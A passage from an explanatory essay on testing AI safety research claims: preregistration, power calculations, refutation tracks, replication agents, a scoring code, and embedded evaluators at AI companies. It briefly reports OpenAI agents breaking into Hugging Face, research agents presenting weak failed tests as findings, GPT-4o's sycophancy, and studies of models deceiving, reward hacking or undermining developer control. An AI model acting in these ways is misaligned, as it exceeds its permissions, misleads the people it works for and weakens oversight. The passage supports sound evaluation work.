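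### Committing to a test in advance

Preregistration addresses vague claims by having researchers publish their hypothesis, measure of success and analysis plan before they collect any data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so researchers can still publish a negative result.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite the example of InstaHide, a method for protecting private training data. In 2020 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that its inventors called it private without saying what that meant. Without a definition, nobody could write a paper claiming to break it. A registered plan would have required the inventors to define the term.

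Navaie would require a registered plan or a written analysis plan for experiments meant to steer alignment research, but not for early exploratory work. AI companies could comply without revealing much. Navaie compares them to drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and analysis plans.

There is little evidence that registered reports would speed up testing in AI. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, remark in passing that registered reports failed because the documentation was extra work that nobody rewarded, but they offer no data on this. They expect AI to reduce that work. Many researchers now work through coding agents, so a program can extract their hypotheses, decisions and failed experiments from the conversations. Such a record could show that researchers changed their hypothesis halfway through, but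 it would not commit them to one at the start.

Preregistering a test doesn't ensure that anyone runs it. Navaie's own preregistered study was still unfinished in July 2026, though its plan made that easy to see.

### How many trials a test needs

Researchers who register a plan have to choose a sample size, which largely determines the cost of an experiment with people. Suppose that debate raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 68%, and researchers want to detect this by comparing one group that sees debates with another that doesn't. The number of independent trials they need in each group is

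n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 0.60 and 0.68. Setting z₁ to 1.96 means that if debate had no effect, the experiment would report one only 5% of the time. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The part in square brackets measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance. The calculation is

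7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2176) / 0.0064 ≈ 560,

or about 1,120 trials in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a rise of only 4 points would take about four times as many. A large effect takes far fewer. To detect a gap like the one between photographs and synthetic images in the second experiment of 2020 (91% against 72%), researchers need only about 62 trials per group.

Small experiments can make a good technique look useless. With 100 trials per group, researchers would miss the 8-point rise about 78% of the time. They would find no significant difference, and some readers would conclude that debate doesn't work.

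The formula assumes independent trials, and several answers from one person are not independent. A knowledgeable person tends to do well on all the questions, so the tenth answer adds less information about people in general than the first answer from somebody new. If each person answers m questions, and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of ρ, researchers have to multiply the number of trials by

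1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The table assumes a correlation of 0.1.

| Questions per person | Multiplier | Trials per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 560 | 560 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1,064 | 107 |
| 48 | 5.7 | 3,192 | 67 |

If each person answers 48 questions instead of 10, the number of trials triples, but each group needs only 40 fewer people. No matter how many questions one person answers, the answers count for at most 1/ρ independent trials, which is 10 here. Researchers can reduce the problem by having everyone judge both with and without debates, so that each person's skill affects both scores. They also need a variety of questions, since 560 people judging the same debate would reveal little about other debates.

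Expert judges make such tests expensive. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) paid judges who had or were completing doctorates £150 for each set of results they ranked. At that rate, 1,120 judgments would cost £168,000.

### Somewhere to publish a refutation

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues address career incentives by proposing a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Critics would get a publication at a leading conference, which would link each refutation to the paper it criticized, as journals do with corrections. Reviewers would look for sound evidence about an influential paper's main claims and reject quibbles. The criticized researchers would have a chance to respond.

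The best precedent Schaeffer and colleagues offer for a refutations track is the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the conference set up because researchers had too little incentive to publish such work. They give no figures on how much difference that track made, and they suggest piloting their own. Opponents can point out that strong refutations already get published, and that one, a critical study of deep reinforcement learning, won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that refutations are harder to get through review because reviewers often don't care about the criticized paper or have ties to the people who wrote it. A new track would also need reviewers, who are already scarce.

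Refutations can also be wrong. One group reported that *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence against adversarial examples, was not robust, but later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. A prestigious track for refutations would draw more attention to all of them, including the wrong ones.

NeurIPS has since adopted a related but older idea, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018. In May 2026, NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would become an official track at that year's conference in December. The announcement acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't reward reproducibility work, and it describes negative results as no less valuable than confirmations. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and they appear in its proceedings rather than those of NeurIPS.

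The track accepts only submissions about work published since 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. That excludes the papers that introduced the five techniques and the early work on sparse autoencoders. A similar window in 2018 would have ruled out the test of guided backpropagation, because the technique was then almost four years old. Critics of older work can still publish in TMLR, but they don't get the conference platform that was supposed to attract them.

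Schaeffer and colleagues had avoided the word "reproducibility" because an experiment can give the same result every time and still support the wrong conclusion. Their example is a group of papers which predicted that AI models would deteriorate as they trained on the output of earlier models. The experiments were repeatable, but each new model trained only on the previous model's output. When other researchers mixed that output with real data, as developers would, the models barely deteriorated. The new NeurIPS track accepts studies that extend a claim to new settings, so it can accept such refutations. ICLR, another leading conference, cites a reproducibility crisis as one reason for its blog post track.

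### Paying for tests

Researchers need time and money to run an experiment before they can publish it. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams with a credible plan to refute an important claim. For a funder that spends £10 million a year on safety, that would be £500,000 to £1 million, enough for about three to six of the £168,000 experiments. Replication projects in psychology and economics, funded by similar grants, show that paid checking can find many results that don't hold up, but they don't show that it finds them sooner. Navaie also mentions replication bounties and prediction markets, which could help funders choose what to test.

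In an adversarial collaboration, supporters and critics of a claim design the experiment together and agree in advance what each result would mean. This would suit disputes like the one over Google DeepMind's test of SAEs, which Sam Marks criticized only after the results were out. If both sides had agreed on a task beforehand, the result would have been harder to dismiss, and it might have persuaded more people because the losing side would have been more likely to acknowledge it. But negotiating a fair test takes time and goodwill, and nobody appears to have measured how well the approach works in AI research.

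### Agents that repeat experiments

If AI agents could check papers, a shortage of people would matter less. Falck and colleagues made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent received a paper with one figure removed. It had an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure by running the experiment, usually on a smaller scale. The team then trained Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding agent, to do these tasks. An AI judge scored each attempt against a marking scheme written for that task.

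Faraday beat two leading coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. On scientific papers it had not seen, it beat them 60% of the time, which is the fairer figure. The scores are also an uncertain guide to good replication. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts on the tasks where their judge disagreed most with a simpler judge. The rank correlation between their judge and the experts was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between two experts was only 0.30, so these attempts were hard to rank, even for experts.

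The other agents' failures show how a replication can go wrong without anyone noticing. One figure came from a study of whether a game-playing agent could learn skills and reuse them on new tasks. Faraday had the agent learn the skills first, but in the best attempt with Claude they were written in by hand, so that attempt could have produced a matching figure without testing whether the agent learned anything.

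Faraday also failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues were confident in, and they warn against treating its failures as evidence against the original papers. Suppose that 90 of 100 published results are sound, and that an agent replicates none of the ten unsound results and 80% of the sound ones. Of its 28 failures, 18 would be on sound results.

Incomplete papers are part of the reason for the wait. Liu and colleagues found that 23 papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements for reproducing them. When agents were given a fuller record of the research, including exact settings and failed attempts, their success rate at reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%.

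Repeating an experiment is also different from devising one that could refute a claim. Rerunning the 2014 code for guided backpropagation would have produced the same sharp pictures and counted as a successful replication. Someone had to think of randomizing the network's weights to find the fault.

Current agents seem much weaker at this kind of thinking than at engineering. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 for each. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

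The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. They presented these failures as findings. One reviewer said an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. An agent with this habit would be a poor critic, because it would report refutations that a larger experiment might overturn.

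The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. The agents were asked to do original research, not specifically refutation. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had nearly all the same problems, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Even without better judgment, agents could be useful once a person has thought of a test. For example, applying the weight-randomization check to a hundred saliency methods is mostly engineering.

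### Navaie's code and its scoring rubric

Under Navaie's code of eight principles, researchers would preregister their work and release their materials, report negative results and conflicts of interest, and match the strength of their claims to the evidence. They would also commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, keep their data and models available, publish attempts to break the result, and maintain a list of what they don't know. Navaie first defines the eighth principle as good intellectual hygiene, such as labelling speculation, but the scoring rubric replaces this with explaining which decisions the results should inform.

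The minimum requirements depend on what the researchers claim.

| Type of claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploratory idea | Label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Finding meant to steer research | Analysis plan, full results and materials for replication |
| Claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk | Independent replication or adversarial testing, and a report on attempts to break the method |
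| Claim used to justify deployment | All eight principles |

These levels keep the burden on new ideas light, which answers the objection that testing everything would be wasteful. But they depend more on what researchers claim than on how many people use the method. The inventors of feature visualization never claimed it reduced catastrophic risk, so their 2017 paper would probably have needed only replication materials. The code would not have required an independent test as the method spread.

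Laboratories might also learn to satisfy the rubric without doing better research. Navaie proposes seven safeguards, including random audits, public logs of anything withheld, and a lottery that selects important claims for independent verification. The lottery deters repeated exaggeration better than a single instance. If it selects 10% of claims, a laboratory with one weak claim has a 90% chance of avoiding selection, while a laboratory with ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none will be selected.

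Following the code takes time that competitors could spend on new models, so Navaie doubts that companies will adopt it on their own. Conferences could require it for publication, funders could pay for the verification, or regulators could include it in their rules. The code has not yet been rigorously tested, so whether it would improve research is unknown. The scoring exercise on eight papers tested only whether people could apply the rubric consistently. Navaie plans to study whether high-scoring papers replicate more often, and then run a controlled trial.

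### Evaluators inside the companies

Better publishing rules do little to speed up tests of systems that outsiders cannot examine. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but serious problems can arise earlier, during training or while the company uses the model internally. It gives the example of OpenAI agents breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which tests of the final model could not have caught.

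On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work at the company on these terms. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

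That power had a large effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This is a serious limitation because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

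Outside review can still influence what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's project is the closest to a rigorous test of a safety method, because it could show that OpenAI's tests miss what they are supposed to measure.

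All four can publish independently, but OpenAI said in its announcement that it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

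*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the Anthropic team started that METR had too few staff and too little independence. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report in October suggests that these ties have not kept it from speaking openly. But Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to a government supervisor.

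Access also needs a clear purpose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This would address the vagueness that has delayed many tests. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

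With enough access, evaluators could compare versions of GPT-4o trained with and without users' ratings, a test that was missing after the model's sycophantic update. But the company would have to agree to pay for a second training run, and it might not do so even if it let evaluators look at its internal systems.
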